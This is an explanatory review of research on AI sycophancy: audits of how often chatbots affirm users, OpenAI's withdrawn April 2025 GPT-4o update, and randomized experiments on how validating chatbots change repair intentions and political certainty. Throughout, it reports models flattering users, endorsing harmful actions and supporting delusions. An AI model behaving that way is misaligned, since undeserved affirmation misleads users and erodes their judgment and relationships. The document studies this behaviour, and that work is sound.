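# Randomized Experiments on How AI Validation Changes People's Decisions

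## What is AI validation, and how do experiments measure its effect?

AI validation is a reply from a chatbot that affirms the user's view, action or self-image, whether or not the user deserves it. For instance, a user describes walking out during a quarrel with a sister, and the chatbot replies that the anger was understandable and leaving was reasonable. Such replies matter more as people take more of their personal questions to chatbots. Since 2025, researchers have run experiments that randomly assign participants to a more affirming or a less affirming chatbot, then compare what the groups believe, intend and do.

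### Validation, sycophancy and social sycophancy

Validation can be accurate, as when a chatbot tells someone who handled a quarrel well that they did. Researchers call it sycophancy when the affirmation or agreement goes beyond what the facts or an impartial judge would support. The word comes from human relations, where a sycophant flatters to gain something. In *Alignment Without Understanding*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) point out that a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, has no such motive. They trace the pattern to training data, design choices and training objectives that favor agreement over accuracy.

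Most early tests measured whether an AI agreed with a claim that testers could check, such as "Nice is the capital of France." Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, argue that this misses much of what happens when people ask for advice. They use the term social sycophancy for excessive affirmation of the user's actions, perspective or self-image. In their example, a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the AI replies "You did what's right for you." The reply affirms the user but contradicts their literal statement, so a test for agreement would not flag it.

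That reply is social sycophancy if the user had wronged someone, but deserved validation if the user was worrying over nothing. Measuring sycophancy therefore requires an outside standard, and much of the disagreement about how common it is comes from using different standards.

### Flattering computers and the GPT-4o update

The earliest forerunner of today's experiments is Fogg and Nass's *Silicon sycophants* (1997), which asked whether people are susceptible to flattery from a computer, and whether it affects them as flattery from a person does. Its 41 participants played a cooperative guessing game with a computer and received one of three types of feedback. The Hiroshima University paper *コンピュータのメッセージがユーザーの気分と行為選択に及ぼす効果* explains that the participant thought of an animal, and the computer asked yes-or-no questions before guessing what it was. Du and colleagues, summarizing research on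 flattering computers, write that flattery improves people's mood and their ratings of the computer, even when they recognize it as insincere or inaccurate.

AI validation drew wide public attention in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The company finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports before the withdrawal that the model flattered users excessively and even supported delusions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

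OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt the model's behavior was slightly off. But OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and the company released the update because the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it.

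### How common validation is

Before turning to experiments on people, Cheng and colleagues audited 11 language models. An earlier version of the paper, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) released under the same title, dates the tests to March through August 2025. The models were those in use at that time:

- OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-4o (in a version older than the withdrawn update)
- Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet
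- Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash
- three Llama models from Meta
- two models from Mistral
- DeepSeek-V3
- Qwen2.5-7B

The researchers gave each model three sets of prompts. The first contained 3,027 requests for personal advice, each with an answer from a Reddit user or a professional columnist. The second contained 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In all of these posts, the forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong. The third contained 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

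Their main measure is the action endorsement rate. For the advice requests and the harmful actions, a language model labeled each reply according to its stance on what the user had done, and the rate is

*replies that explicitly affirm ÷ (replies that explicitly affirm + replies that explicitly do not affirm).*

On the advice requests, GPT-4o affirmed the user in 577 replies and declined to in 55, an affirmation rate of 91%. The human advisers affirmed the user in 369 replies and declined to in 574, a rate of 39%. On the forum posts, where the models only had to give a verdict, they sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. They endorsed the harmful actions in 47% of cases on average, ranging from 22% for Qwen to 71% for DeepSeek.

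The abstract summarizes these results as AI affirming users' actions "49% more often than humans." The difference is in percentage points, and the 49 is probably the rounded mean of the three results (48, 51 and 47). The paper's second figure labels each model's bar with its distance from the 39% human baseline. On the advice requests, the individual models' rates run from 77% to 94% and average 87%, which is 48 points above the human rate and more than twice as high. A relative increase of 49% would put the models at only about 58%. Press reports such as Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* repeated "48 percent more" without specifying percentage points, and so understated the finding.

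The rate also leaves out every reply that affirms only implicitly or takes no stance, which works in the opposite direction. On the advice requests, this removes between 57% and 86% of a model's replies and 68% of the human ones. Cheng and colleagues excluded these replies because two human annotators agreed on only 49% of replies when choosing among four labels, but on 84% when deciding only whether a reply explicitly affirmed the user. As a share of all replies, explicit affirmation falls to about 12% for humans, 19% for GPT-4o and 39% for GPT-5, and the gap with humans disappears for Qwen and Mistral's smaller model. The most cautious reading is that when these models took a clear stance, they took the user's side far more often than people did. It is harder to say how the excluded replies affect users, since people often read a "neutral" reply as approval.

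Few newer measurements use the same method. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) applied nearly the same one to small open-weight models, which anyone can download. Before any corrective training, these models differed from the human rate on advice requests by 17.8 points, a much smaller gap than in 2025. They endorsed 34% of harmful actions, but sided with 75% of the forum posters whom the community had judged to be in the wrong.

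The most recent figures for commercial chatbots come from Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*. They tested ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash for four behaviors: validating the user, softening criticism, accepting the user's framing, and telling each side of the same conflict that they are not at fault. Pooled across the four behaviors, rates ranged from 57% to 82% in the consumer apps and from 45% to 68% through the developer interface. Three of the four models scored higher in the app, and DeepSeek scored lower. Most audits use the developer interface, so they may well understate how often ordinary users encounter these behaviors.

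Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, question what such scores measure. They had a model rewrite human comments from the same forum in a more considerate tone while keeping the verdict that the poster was in the wrong. The rewritten comments scored as much more sycophantic, although 98% of the verdicts were unchanged. Their own test compares a model's verdict when the user tells the story in the first person with its verdict on a neutral third-person version. A score of 0.5 means the verdict does not shift, and a higher score means it shifts toward the user. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50.

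This does not refute Klem and Peters, because a model could give the same verdict on a story in either grammatical person and still side with whichever party chose the facts. Only a retelling by the opponent would reveal that. Developers' own tests add little to the comparison. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's automated audit gave Claude Opus 5.5 an average of 1.60 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, but the scale has no human baseline. The 48-point gap is therefore best treated as a finding about 2025 models. Current chatbots still validate users often, and how much of that validation is undeserved depends heavily on the test.

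### How an experiment isolates the effect

An audit of what chatbots write can't show how it affects readers. Surveying people who already use an agreeable chatbot wouldn't help much either, since people who are already sure of themselves may be more likely to choose one. Random assignment addresses this problem. A computer randomly selects who uses the validating chatbot, so the groups start out alike on average in temperament, age and the seriousness of their conflicts. If the groups differ afterwards by more than chance would produce, the difference in treatment caused it.

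Experiments measure the effect of AI validation by comparing participants who receive it with a comparison group. The comparison group may use a disapproving AI, a neutral one, no AI, or a default model, which is an ordinary chatbot given no instruction to be more or less agreeable. A difference between validated and criticized participants could come from the validation, the criticism, or both.

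Most of these studies collect answers on rating scales, typically from 1 to 7, where 1 might mean "strongly disagree" and 7 "strongly agree." Researchers often average several related questions into one score. Ratings are easy to collect and can detect small differences, but they are open to demand effects, in which participants change their answers because of what they guess the researchers hope to find. Another concern is ecological validity, which is how closely the people, tasks and AI in a study resemble those of ordinary life.

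A study with six outcomes and several ways of analyzing each has many chances of producing a striking result by luck. Researchers can guard against this by preregistering, which means making a dated public record of their hypotheses and analyses before they see the data. Preregistration does not fix a weak design, but it lets readers tell a planned test from a pattern someone noticed later.

### Reading an effect size

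A live-chat experiment by Cheng and colleagues, for example, measured repair intention, a participant's stated willingness to apologize, improve the situation or change their own behavior after a conflict. On a 7-point scale, participants who talked to a validating AI scored 0.49 points lower than those who talked to a disapproving one (95% confidence interval −0.75 to −0.22). The interval shows how precise the estimate is. If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true difference. This interval excludes zero, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but the true difference could plausibly be as small as 0.22 points or as large as 0.75.

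Half a point means little until one knows how much people differ anyway. If nearly everyone answers between 4 and 5, it is a large shift; if answers cover the whole scale, it is a modest one. The standardized effect size, written *d*, takes this into account by dividing the difference between the groups by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of the spread of individual scores. Here the spread can be worked out from the published interval, taking the 800 participants as two groups of 400:

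- The interval is 0.53 points wide. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate, so the standard error is 0.53 ÷ 3.92 ≈ 0.135.
- The standard error of a difference between two groups of 400 equals the SD multiplied by √(1/400 + 1/400), or 0.0707. The SD is therefore 0.135 ÷ 0.0707 ≈ 1.9 points.
- The effect size is *d* = −0.49 ÷ 1.9 ≈ −0.26.

By a common rule of thumb, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of −0.26 means that the average validated participant scores at about the 40th percentile of the comparison group. If one person were picked at random from each group, the person from the comparison group would be more willing to make amends about 57 times in 100. The groups differ on average, but their scores overlap a great deal.

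The result also appears in the paper as a reduction of roughly 10%. Percentages like this need careful interpretation because a scale that starts at 1 has no natural zero. If the same answers had been numbered from 0 to 6, the reduction would have been about 13%, but *d* would have been the same.

### Beliefs, intentions and actions

The meaning of an effect depends on whether the study measured a belief, an intention, or an action. A belief is what a person takes to be true, such as "I was in the right." An intention is what the person plans to do, such as apologize, and an action is the apology itself. Validation could change one without the others. Someone may become more certain they were right and still apologize to keep the peace, or may intend to call their brother and never do it. The wording of questions can also blur these distinctions. One item in the repair scale of Cheng and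 colleagues, "I should apologize for what happened," is closer to a belief about duty than to a plan.

Actions are harder to measure because they usually happen after the participant has left the study, but researchers can build one into the session. In *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, a companion experiment on favors instead of flattery, Fogg and Nass (1997) measured how much help participants gave to a computer. People did more for a computer that had helped them earlier than for a different one. Some recent experiments on validation also have participants make choices for real money. Others measure reliance, which means acting on an AI's output. Reliance becomes overreliance when the output is wrong and the person could have done better without it.

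## Does validation make people less willing to repair a conflict?

The most direct evidence comes from three preregistered experiments that Cheng and colleagues ran with 2,405 people in the United States. In all three, participants whose AI validated them felt more in the right about a conflict, and less willing to make amends, than those whose AI disapproved of their actions. The difference in willingness to make amends was substantial when people imagined themselves in a stranger's conflict and modest when they discussed one of their own. The effect of validation compared with a neutral AI is less clear, and the one large study to test something similar found no difference.

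### Imagined conflicts: the vignette experiments

In experiments 2a (804 participants) and 2b (801 participants), people imagined themselves in vignettes, or short written situations. The researchers based these on four r/AmITheAsshole posts in which the forum had blamed the poster but GPT-4o had not. In one, a man tells his relatives at Christmas that his wife is pregnant, three weeks after his brother's wife had a miscarriage. The sister-in-law finds out and cries for the rest of the holiday. In another, a teenager tells her mother's family that her aunt is the one who actually raised her.

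Each participant read one situation and one reply to it. Cheng and colleagues used GPT-4o's own answer as the validating reply. In the pregnancy story, it called sharing the news natural and praised the man for handling things cautiously. For the disapproving reply, they had GPT-4o rewrite its answer using the arguments of a forum user who had blamed the poster. The rewrite criticized the timing and pointed out that the man could have told his parents privately later. Because one reply was a rewrite of the other, the two were similar in style but took opposite sides.

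Participants then wrote their impression of the reply and a message to the other person in the story. Next, they rated from 1 to 7 how right or wrong their behavior had been. They also rated three statements about apologizing, making things better and changing themselves, and the researchers averaged these three ratings into a score for repair intention.

In the first vignette experiment (2a), the researchers also varied the tone of the replies, making half warm and casual and half neutral. In the second (2b), all replies had the neutral tone, but the researchers told half of the participants that a person had written the reply and the other half that an AI had.

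The table gives the results of both and of the live-chat experiment described below. Each figure is the validated group's rating minus the disapproved group's on the 7-point scale, with its 95% confidence interval.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Repair intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a: vignettes, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) |
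| 2b: vignettes, "human" or "AI" author | 801 | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) |
| 3: live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |

All six differences remained statistically significant after a correction for testing several outcomes. In the vignettes, the change was arguably harmful, because forum users who read the same stories had concluded that the poster was at fault. A participant who felt in the right after reading the validating reply had therefore moved away from an outside judgment.

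### Real conflicts: the live chat

In experiment 3, participants discussed a conflict from their own past. Cheng and colleagues recruited 1,713 people and screened out 881, keeping those who had experienced something "very similar" to one of four examples:

- going to an ex's art show without telling one's partner
- telling a friend's crush about her feelings for him
- leaving a sibling off the guest list for a small party
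- talking at length about a new relationship to a friend who was going through a breakup

After an attention check, 800 people remained. The researchers chose fairly minor conflicts in which reasonable people could side with either party, partly to avoid distressing anyone.

Each participant described the conflict to one of two versions of GPT-4o and exchanged eight rounds of messages with it. Hidden instructions told the validating version to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the disapproving version to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable." Both had to remain polite and empathic, and neither could suggest an action, such as apologizing, unless the participant asked about it. Unprompted advice against apologizing therefore does not explain why the validated participants became less willing to apologize.

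The standardized effect on repair intention is about −0.26, as calculated in the previous section, and the same calculation gives about 0.6 for feeling in the right. The conversations therefore changed how right people felt considerably more than they changed their willingness to repair the conflict.

Unlike the vignettes, these conflicts had no outside judgment of who was at fault. The validating chatbot approved of all its participants and the disapproving chatbot criticized all of its own, regardless of how they had behaved. The experiment shows that the AI's stance influences how people judge their own conflicts, but not that the validated participants judged them less accurately, since some may not have owed anyone an apology.

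### Why the live-chat effects were smaller

Cheng and colleagues did not test why the effects shrank, but their published figures offer some clues. The figures give each difference both in points and as a percentage of the disapproved group's average, so each group's average can be calculated. In the live chat, for example, validated participants felt 1.04 points more in the right, an increase of 25%. The disapproved group's average was therefore 1.04 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 4.2, and the validated group's was about 5.2. The averages below are approximate because the published percentages are rounded.

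| Experiment | In the right: disapproved | In the right: validated | Repair: disapproved | Repair: validated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | 3.3 | 5.3 | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| 2b | 3.6 | 5.1 | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 5.2 | 4.9 | 4.4 |

Validated participants felt about equally right in all three experiments, but the disapproved groups differed. People who imagined someone else's conflict rated themselves on the "wrong" side of the scale after a single critical paragraph, whereas people who discussed their own conflict rated themselves near the midpoint after eight rounds of criticism. This makes sense if people already have a settled view of their own quarrels and know details that favor them. Choosing ambiguous conflicts would also have given them more room to disagree with the chatbot.

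Participants whose actions the AI disapproved of were about equally willing to make amends in all three experiments, but those it validated were more willing in the live chat than in the vignettes. This may be because a real friendship or marriage gives people a reason to make peace even when they think they were right, while a fictional relationship does not. However, the experiments also differed in their participants, their conflicts and the length of the exchange, which could also explain the difference.

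### The letters to the other person

Cheng and colleagues also analyzed the messages that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, which are closer to behavior than ratings of what they should do. Of the participants who had read a disapproving reply, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a validating reply.

This result comes from the vignette experiments, since participants in the live chat did not write such a message. The vignette participants wrote to a fictional person about something they had not done, and they did not send their messages. The analysis was also exploratory, not a planned test of a hypothesis.

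The wording of the task may have increased the difference. Cheng and colleagues asked participants to explain to the other person "why you are in the right or in the wrong" just after an AI had told them which it was, so some may have repeated the AI's verdict. Writing the letter could also have affected participants' later ratings, because people who have just defended themselves in writing may be reluctant to say they should apologize. The letters show that the effect extends beyond ratings on a scale, but they are weak evidence about what people would write to a real sister or friend.

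### Warm tone, human authorship and perceived objectivity

The chatbot's verdict mattered in experiment 2a, but a warm tone had no significant effect on either outcome, and validation did not work significantly better when it was warm. In response to the pregnancy story, for example, the warm validating reply began "Hey there, you're definitely not in the wrong" and the neutral one began "You're not in the wrong." The experiment could have missed a small difference, though. Each combination of verdict and tone had only about 200 participants, so the effect of validation could have differed by nearly half a point between the two tones without reaching significance.

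In Experiment 2b, participants trusted the reply more and rated it more highly when they believed a person had written it. But validation changed their judgments by about the same amount whether they believed the reply came from a person or an AI.

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a more explicit warning would reduce the chatbot's influence. They used the same live-chat procedure with 2,610 people, all of whom talked to the validating chatbot. Only the banner above the chat differed. One group saw no banner, a second read that the chatbot was AI, a third read that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and a fourth also read that this harms relationships and well-being. Both warnings made people trust the chatbot less and see it as less objective, but none of the banners significantly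 changed how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the conflict.

The researchers preregistered a strict standard for calling a label ineffective, which required the confidence interval to exclude any improvement of 0.15 standard deviations or more. The plain AI banner and the stronger warning both met this standard for repair intention, but neither met it for feeling in the right, where the intervals included improvements of up to 0.19 and 0.20. A small benefit is therefore possible, but even 0.20 would be only about a third of the difference between the validating and disapproving chatbots in the original live chat. The experiment is not a replication of the original effect because every participant received validation.

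In experiment 2b, Cheng and colleagues found that validation had a stronger effect among participants who considered the adviser objective, both in raising their sense of being right (interaction estimate 0.72) and in lowering their intention to repair the conflict (−0.52). This makes intuitive sense, because agreement from a neutral outsider carries more weight than agreement from a loyal friend. The pattern would be worrying if users cannot tell a neutral adviser from a loyal one. When participants in the live chat described their impressions, 7% of those with the validating chatbot and 8% of those with the disapproving one mentioned that it was objective or unbiased.

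But the researchers did not randomly assign how objective the adviser seemed. They asked about it after participants had read the reply, and participants may have called the adviser objective because a validating reply had convinced them. The warning labels were randomly assigned and did change perceived objectivity, but only by 0.11 standard deviations, which is too little to show whether a larger change would weaken the effect.

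The effects hardly changed when the researchers took demographics, personality and attitudes toward AI into account. In 2a, people with more positive attitudes toward AI felt even more in the right after validation, but this pattern did not clearly reappear in the live chat. The evidence suggests that the effect was not confined to any group the researchers looked at, which is a weaker claim than Cheng and colleagues' conclusion that almost anyone can be susceptible.

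### Does validation leave out the other person's side?

Cheng and colleagues suggest that validation makes people less willing to repair a conflict partly by keeping attention on the user. Someone who hears only that their anger was understandable has little reason to think about how their sister saw the evening, so they may see less to apologize for.

Cheng and colleagues used GPT-4o to label whether each chatbot message in the live chat mentioned another person and whether it considered that person's perspective. Two human experts checked 100 messages for each label and agreed with GPT-4o on 85% to 94% of them. The validating chatbot mentioned other people less often than the disapproving one, and fewer than 10% of its messages considered another person's perspective. The disapproving chatbot considered other people's perspectives much more often.

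This analysis, also exploratory, establishes only the first step of the explanation, because it describes what the chatbots wrote and not what the participants thought. The instructions also partly account for the difference, since a chatbot that must explain why someone was wrong will naturally mention the person they hurt. A proper test would vary validation and discussion of the other person's side separately. For instance, a chatbot could tell all users that they were right but explain the other person's side to only some of them. If the explanation is correct, those users should be more willing to make amends. Cheng and colleagues did not run such a comparison.

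A separate study tested the second step of the explanation, that validated people consider the other person less. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, found that people who used a validating AI for three weeks were less satisfied with their social lives than people who used a neutral one. One possible reason was that the validating AI had turned users against the people they described, so the researchers ran a preregistered study of conflict scenarios with 1,099 participants. After a single conversation, those who had talked to the validating AI did not blame the other person more than those who had talked to the neutral AI, and they were no worse at taking that person's perspective.

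The researchers made the neutral AI by having GPT-4o write a reply with no instructions about which side to take, then removing any validating language in a second pass. It was meant to present several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. Over the three-week study, the validating AI still gave more self-focused and less prosocial advice than the neutral one. The replies therefore seem to differ as Cheng and colleagues suggest, but the expected change in participants' thinking did not appear.

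The two results are easy to mistake for a direct contradiction. In fact, the conflict studies have no outcome in common:

| | Cheng and colleagues | Ibrahim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| How right the participant felt | measured | not reported |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | measured | not reported |
| Blame placed on the other person | not reported | measured |
| Participant's perspective-taking | not reported | measured |
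| Comparison group | disapproving AI | neutral AI |

Feeling in the right and blaming the other person are closely related, but one can occur without the other. Someone might decide that leaving a sibling off the guest list was reasonable and still not blame the sibling for being hurt. Willingness to apologize can also change without any change in perspective-taking. The two papers' most similar outcome is the inclination to bring further problems to the AI, which was higher with validation in both.

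The different comparison groups also matter, because part of the live-chat effect may come from criticism, which a neutral comparison removes. If Ibrahim and colleagues divided their 1,099 participants evenly between the two AIs, they would almost certainly have detected a difference as large as the live-chat effect on repair, 0.26 standard deviations. But if half of that effect came from criticism, only 0.13 would remain, and they would have missed a difference that small about four times in ten.

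The null result is therefore good evidence against a large rise in blame or a large loss of perspective-taking after one conversation. It is weaker evidence against small changes, and no direct evidence about willingness to apologize. An experiment that measured how willing people were to repair a conflict after a validating, neutral or disapproving chat would resolve much of the disagreement.

### A small study of moral dilemmas

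Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Right vs. Being Right*, also used a neutral comparison but reached a less reassuring conclusion. They studied 31 people in South Korea using questionnaires and interviews. Participants considered three dilemmas: whether to report a friend's confession to a crime when an innocent person was under suspicion, whether to reveal that a friend's fiancé had been unfaithful, and whether to support a sibling's failing business if doing so would end a romantic relationship.

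Every participant interacted with all three styles of AI, one for each dilemma, in a balanced random order. An "active" sycophantic AI praised the participant's choice and disparaged the alternative. A "passive" one withheld judgment and stressed that the decision was the participant's own. The neutral AI set out the advantages and disadvantages of both options. This design removes differences between people from the comparison, since each participant is compared with themselves. It also lets participants notice the contrast between the styles, which raises the risk of demand effects.

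Participants changed their choice in only three of the 93 conversations (3.2%). Their confidence in the choice, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose by 9.0 points with the active style, 8.4 with the passive style and 4.7 with the neutral one. They also gave less dogmatic answers after the neutral conversations. Their average score on the dogmatism questions, where higher scores mean less dogmatic thinking, was 5.18 with the neutral AI, 4.29 with the passive one and 4.09 with the active one.

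Ryu and colleagues describe this as sycophancy reducing open-minded thinking. But they measured open-mindedness only after each conversation, so the neutral AI may have increased it instead. The neutral AI deliberately challenged participants with questions such as "Have you considered both sides?", and people who have just answered such questions are likely to report having thought about both sides. That could explain why this study found a difference in open-mindedness when the much larger study by Ibrahim and colleagues found none in perspective-taking.

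The interviews suggest that validation might also affect a conflict by making people feel they have already talked about it enough. One participant said of the active style, "After a few conversations, I felt there was no need to talk anymore." In an experiment with 592 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that participants felt more strongly that they had talked their situation through enough after a validating chat than after a neutral one (*d* = 0.26). If that feeling keeps people from raising the matter with the person involved, validation could delay a reconciliation without making anyone more hostile. Neither study followed participants to see whether this happened.

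Ryu and colleagues measured responsibility only by asking whether participants felt that the decision was their own. The answers differed little between the styles (*p* = 0.051). Feeling that a decision is your own is different from being at fault in a quarrel, so the study is better evidence about how people deliberate than about whether they make amends.

### Published responses to the experiments

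No independent replication or reanalysis of the three experiments appears to have been published by early December 2026. The follow-up studies by Ibrahim and colleagues share several authors with the original paper. Experiment 2b reproduced the main result of 2a with new participants, but it used the same four stories and the same replies. An effect specific to those texts would appear in both experiments, so the live chat is an important check, even though its effects were smaller.

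Alongside the paper, *Science* published Anat Perry's commentary *In defense of social friction* (2026). Perry, a social psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, told Scientific American that other people's disapproval is unpleasant but teaches us how to behave around them: "It doesn't make us feel good, this friction, but we learn from it." On this view, a person who hears only agreement would gradually become worse at dealing with others. This goes well beyond the experimental findings, because Cheng and colleagues measured one judgment after one exchange, not a social skill developing over months. Still, it suggests why even a modest drop in people's intention to repair a conflict could matter, since apologizing and hearing the answer is one way people find out they were wrong.

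In July 2026, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University criticized the paper in a letter, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. Meng accepts that the experiments establish a causal effect but questions the paper's human standard, arguing that highly rated online comments and expert answers may not reflect how people respond to one another in real life, where friends also flatter each other. Simanaitis (2026) quotes the exchange at length in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*.

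This objection applies mainly to the audit of AI models, which compared AI replies with human ones. The live chat compared two chatbots, so its results do not depend on how often people flatter each other. In the vignettes, the forum's verdict matters only for deciding that the validation was undeserved. Cheng and colleagues say in their published reply to Meng that they chose people with no stake in the conflict because users often expect a neutral outside opinion from AI. They add that using the judgments of paid online workers instead gave similar results. They write that it is an open question whether close friends would side with the user more or less often than such strangers do.

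Meng's letter also led to a discussion of which part of a validating reply affects people's willingness to make amends. Cheng and colleagues agree that researchers should separate emotional validation from perceived authority, and they point to the warm and neutral replies in experiment 2a as a first step. However, a warm tone is not quite the same as emotional validation, since a reply can take someone's hurt seriously and still tell them they behaved badly. The live chat comes closer to separating sympathy from approval, because both chatbots had instructions to be empathic and acknowledge the user's feelings, but they differed in whether they approved of what the user had done. The results therefore suggest that approval of the action, more than sympathy for the person, explains the difference in willingness to make amends.

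## Does validation make opinions more extreme and people more sure of themselves?

Validation can also affect views unrelated to the user's own conduct. In three experiments on political opinions, a short conversation with a validating chatbot made people's attitudes slightly more extreme and more certain, and a disagreeing chatbot had the opposite effect. A smaller experiment on less divisive topics compared chatbots ranging from objective to strongly sycophantic and found no significant difference in average confidence gains. The findings are compatible because the smaller experiment would probably have missed an effect as small as the one in the political experiments.

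### Three experiments on political opinions

Rathje, Ye and colleagues ran the political experiments with 3,285 participants in all and reported them in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, a preprint released in September 2025. No revised or journal version appears to have followed by early December 2026.

In the first experiment, 1,083 people in the United States had a short conversation with GPT-4o. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, describes the four groups:

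- The validating chatbot had instructions to affirm the participant's perspective on gun control.
- The disagreeing chatbot had instructions to question the participant's beliefs and open them up to other perspectives.
- The default chatbot discussed gun control with no special instructions.
- In the control group, the chatbot talked about owning cats and dogs.

The control group shows how much people's answers drift when they answer the same questions twice. But its members did not discuss politics, so a difference between this group and another could come partly from the other group having spent a few minutes thinking about gun control.

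The later experiments changed the topics and the models:

| Experiment | Participants | Models | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,083 | GPT-4o | Gun control |
| 2 | 1,019 | GPT-5 | Abortion, immigration and universal healthcare |
| 3 | 1,183 | GPT-5, Claude and Gemini | Chatbots with and without facts; no default group |

Participants rated how much they agreed with a policy and how certain they were before and after the conversation. Extremity is the distance between a person's opinion and the middle of the scale, so it can rise for both supporters and opponents. It differs from certainty because someone can be quite sure of a moderate view.

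### What each chatbot did to extremity and certainty

Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that the validating chatbot in the first experiment raised extremity by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04. The disagreeing chatbot lowered extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group. Iyer names the control group only for the last figure, but the design implies the same comparison for the other two. According to the abstract, the disagreeing chatbots also lowered certainty.

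These shifts are small. On a scale from 0 to 100, a supporter of gun control who started at 80 would move to about 83 after validation, and an opponent who started at 20 would move to about 17. Iyer does not report how widely the scores varied, which is needed to calculate a standardized effect size. Still, the shifts followed a single short conversation and moved opposing sides further apart.

If both extremity figures are relative to the control group, the validating and disagreeing groups ended up 4.96 points apart, and validation accounts for slightly more than half of that gap. Without a control group, the experiment would have shown the gap but not how much of it came from validation.

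The default chatbot, unprompted GPT-4o, is the closest to ordinary use. Rathje and colleagues had predicted that it would make attitudes more extreme, but Iyer reports that it did not do so significantly. It could still have a small effect. An increase of one point, for example, would be less than half the effect of the validating chatbot and so harder to detect. The average could also hide differences between users, because UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that how certain a user sounds measurably affects how sycophantic the reply is.

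Iyer takes the result to mean that default GPT-4o did not behave like a sycophantic chatbot in this experiment. It may instead have been agreeable in manner but given information from both sides. That would fit the argument of the Financial Times's data editor, summarized in Semafor's *AI flattery makes you meaner, study finds* (2026), that AIs tend to move users toward mainstream consensus and expert judgment. An experiment with paid choices also found that the gap narrowed between people who first leaned in opposite directions. For political opinions, then, the evidence of harm comes from chatbots instructed to validate, and it does not necessarily apply to chatbots as people normally use them.

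### One-sided facts and flattery

A validating chatbot can tell a supporter of gun control that their view is thoughtful, and it can also list statistics in favor of gun control. To separate the two, the third experiment had some validating and disagreeing chatbots supply facts about the topic, while others only affirmed or challenged the participant.

When the chatbots supplied facts, participants who talked to the validating one ended up with more extreme attitudes than those who talked to the disagreeing one. Without facts, the two groups did not differ in extremity. Rathje and colleagues conclude that one-sided facts caused the changes in extremity and certainty, while validation explained why people enjoyed the conversation.

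This suggests that people were responding to evidence, but a skewed selection of it. A supporter of gun control who hears five good arguments for it and none against has some reason to become more confident. The mistake is to treat those arguments as a fair sample when the chatbot chose them to match the supporter's opinion.

The conclusion that flattery alone has no effect on extremity is less certain. One pair of groups differed significantly and the other did not, but a separate test is needed to show that the effect differed between the pairs. The 1,183 participants were split among at least four groups, which averaged fewer than 300 people each, so the study could have missed a small effect of flattery.

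*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment on ranked-choice voting, in which voters list candidates in order of preference. The researchers randomly varied whether the AI's information favored or opposed the system, and whether its tone was neutral or highly sycophantic. Slanted information strongly affected attitudes, and sycophancy had a smaller but significant effect of its own.

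Unlike in the other experiment, the slant of the information in the voting study did not depend on what the participant already believed, so the study tests persuasion more than reinforcement. Many participants may also have had no firm opinion about such a little-known policy, so tone could have mattered more. Still, both experiments suggest that the choice of facts has more influence than tone. A chatbot that stopped complimenting users but kept selecting facts to suit them would probably still push opinions apart.

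### Feeling better than average

Validating chatbots also raised participants' opinions of themselves. Rathje and colleagues measured how far people saw themselves as "better than average" on desirable traits, including intelligence and empathy. Psychologists have long used such comparisons because most people place themselves above the middle on these traits, though at most half can be above it.

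A particular person's high self-rating may be accurate. But a short chat about immigration is unlikely to make anyone more intelligent or empathetic, so if one randomly assigned group rates itself higher than another afterward, the conversation has changed how its members see themselves, not their abilities.

The finding is notable because the chatbot's instructions concerned the participant's political perspective, not their character. People may have taken agreement as a sign of their own good judgment, or the chatbot may have praised them directly while agreeing. The abstract doesn't give the effect size or the comparison group. If that group talked to the disagreeing chatbot, some of the difference could come from people feeling less clever after being challenged. The effect may also be short-lived, since a three-week experiment found no change in self-image.

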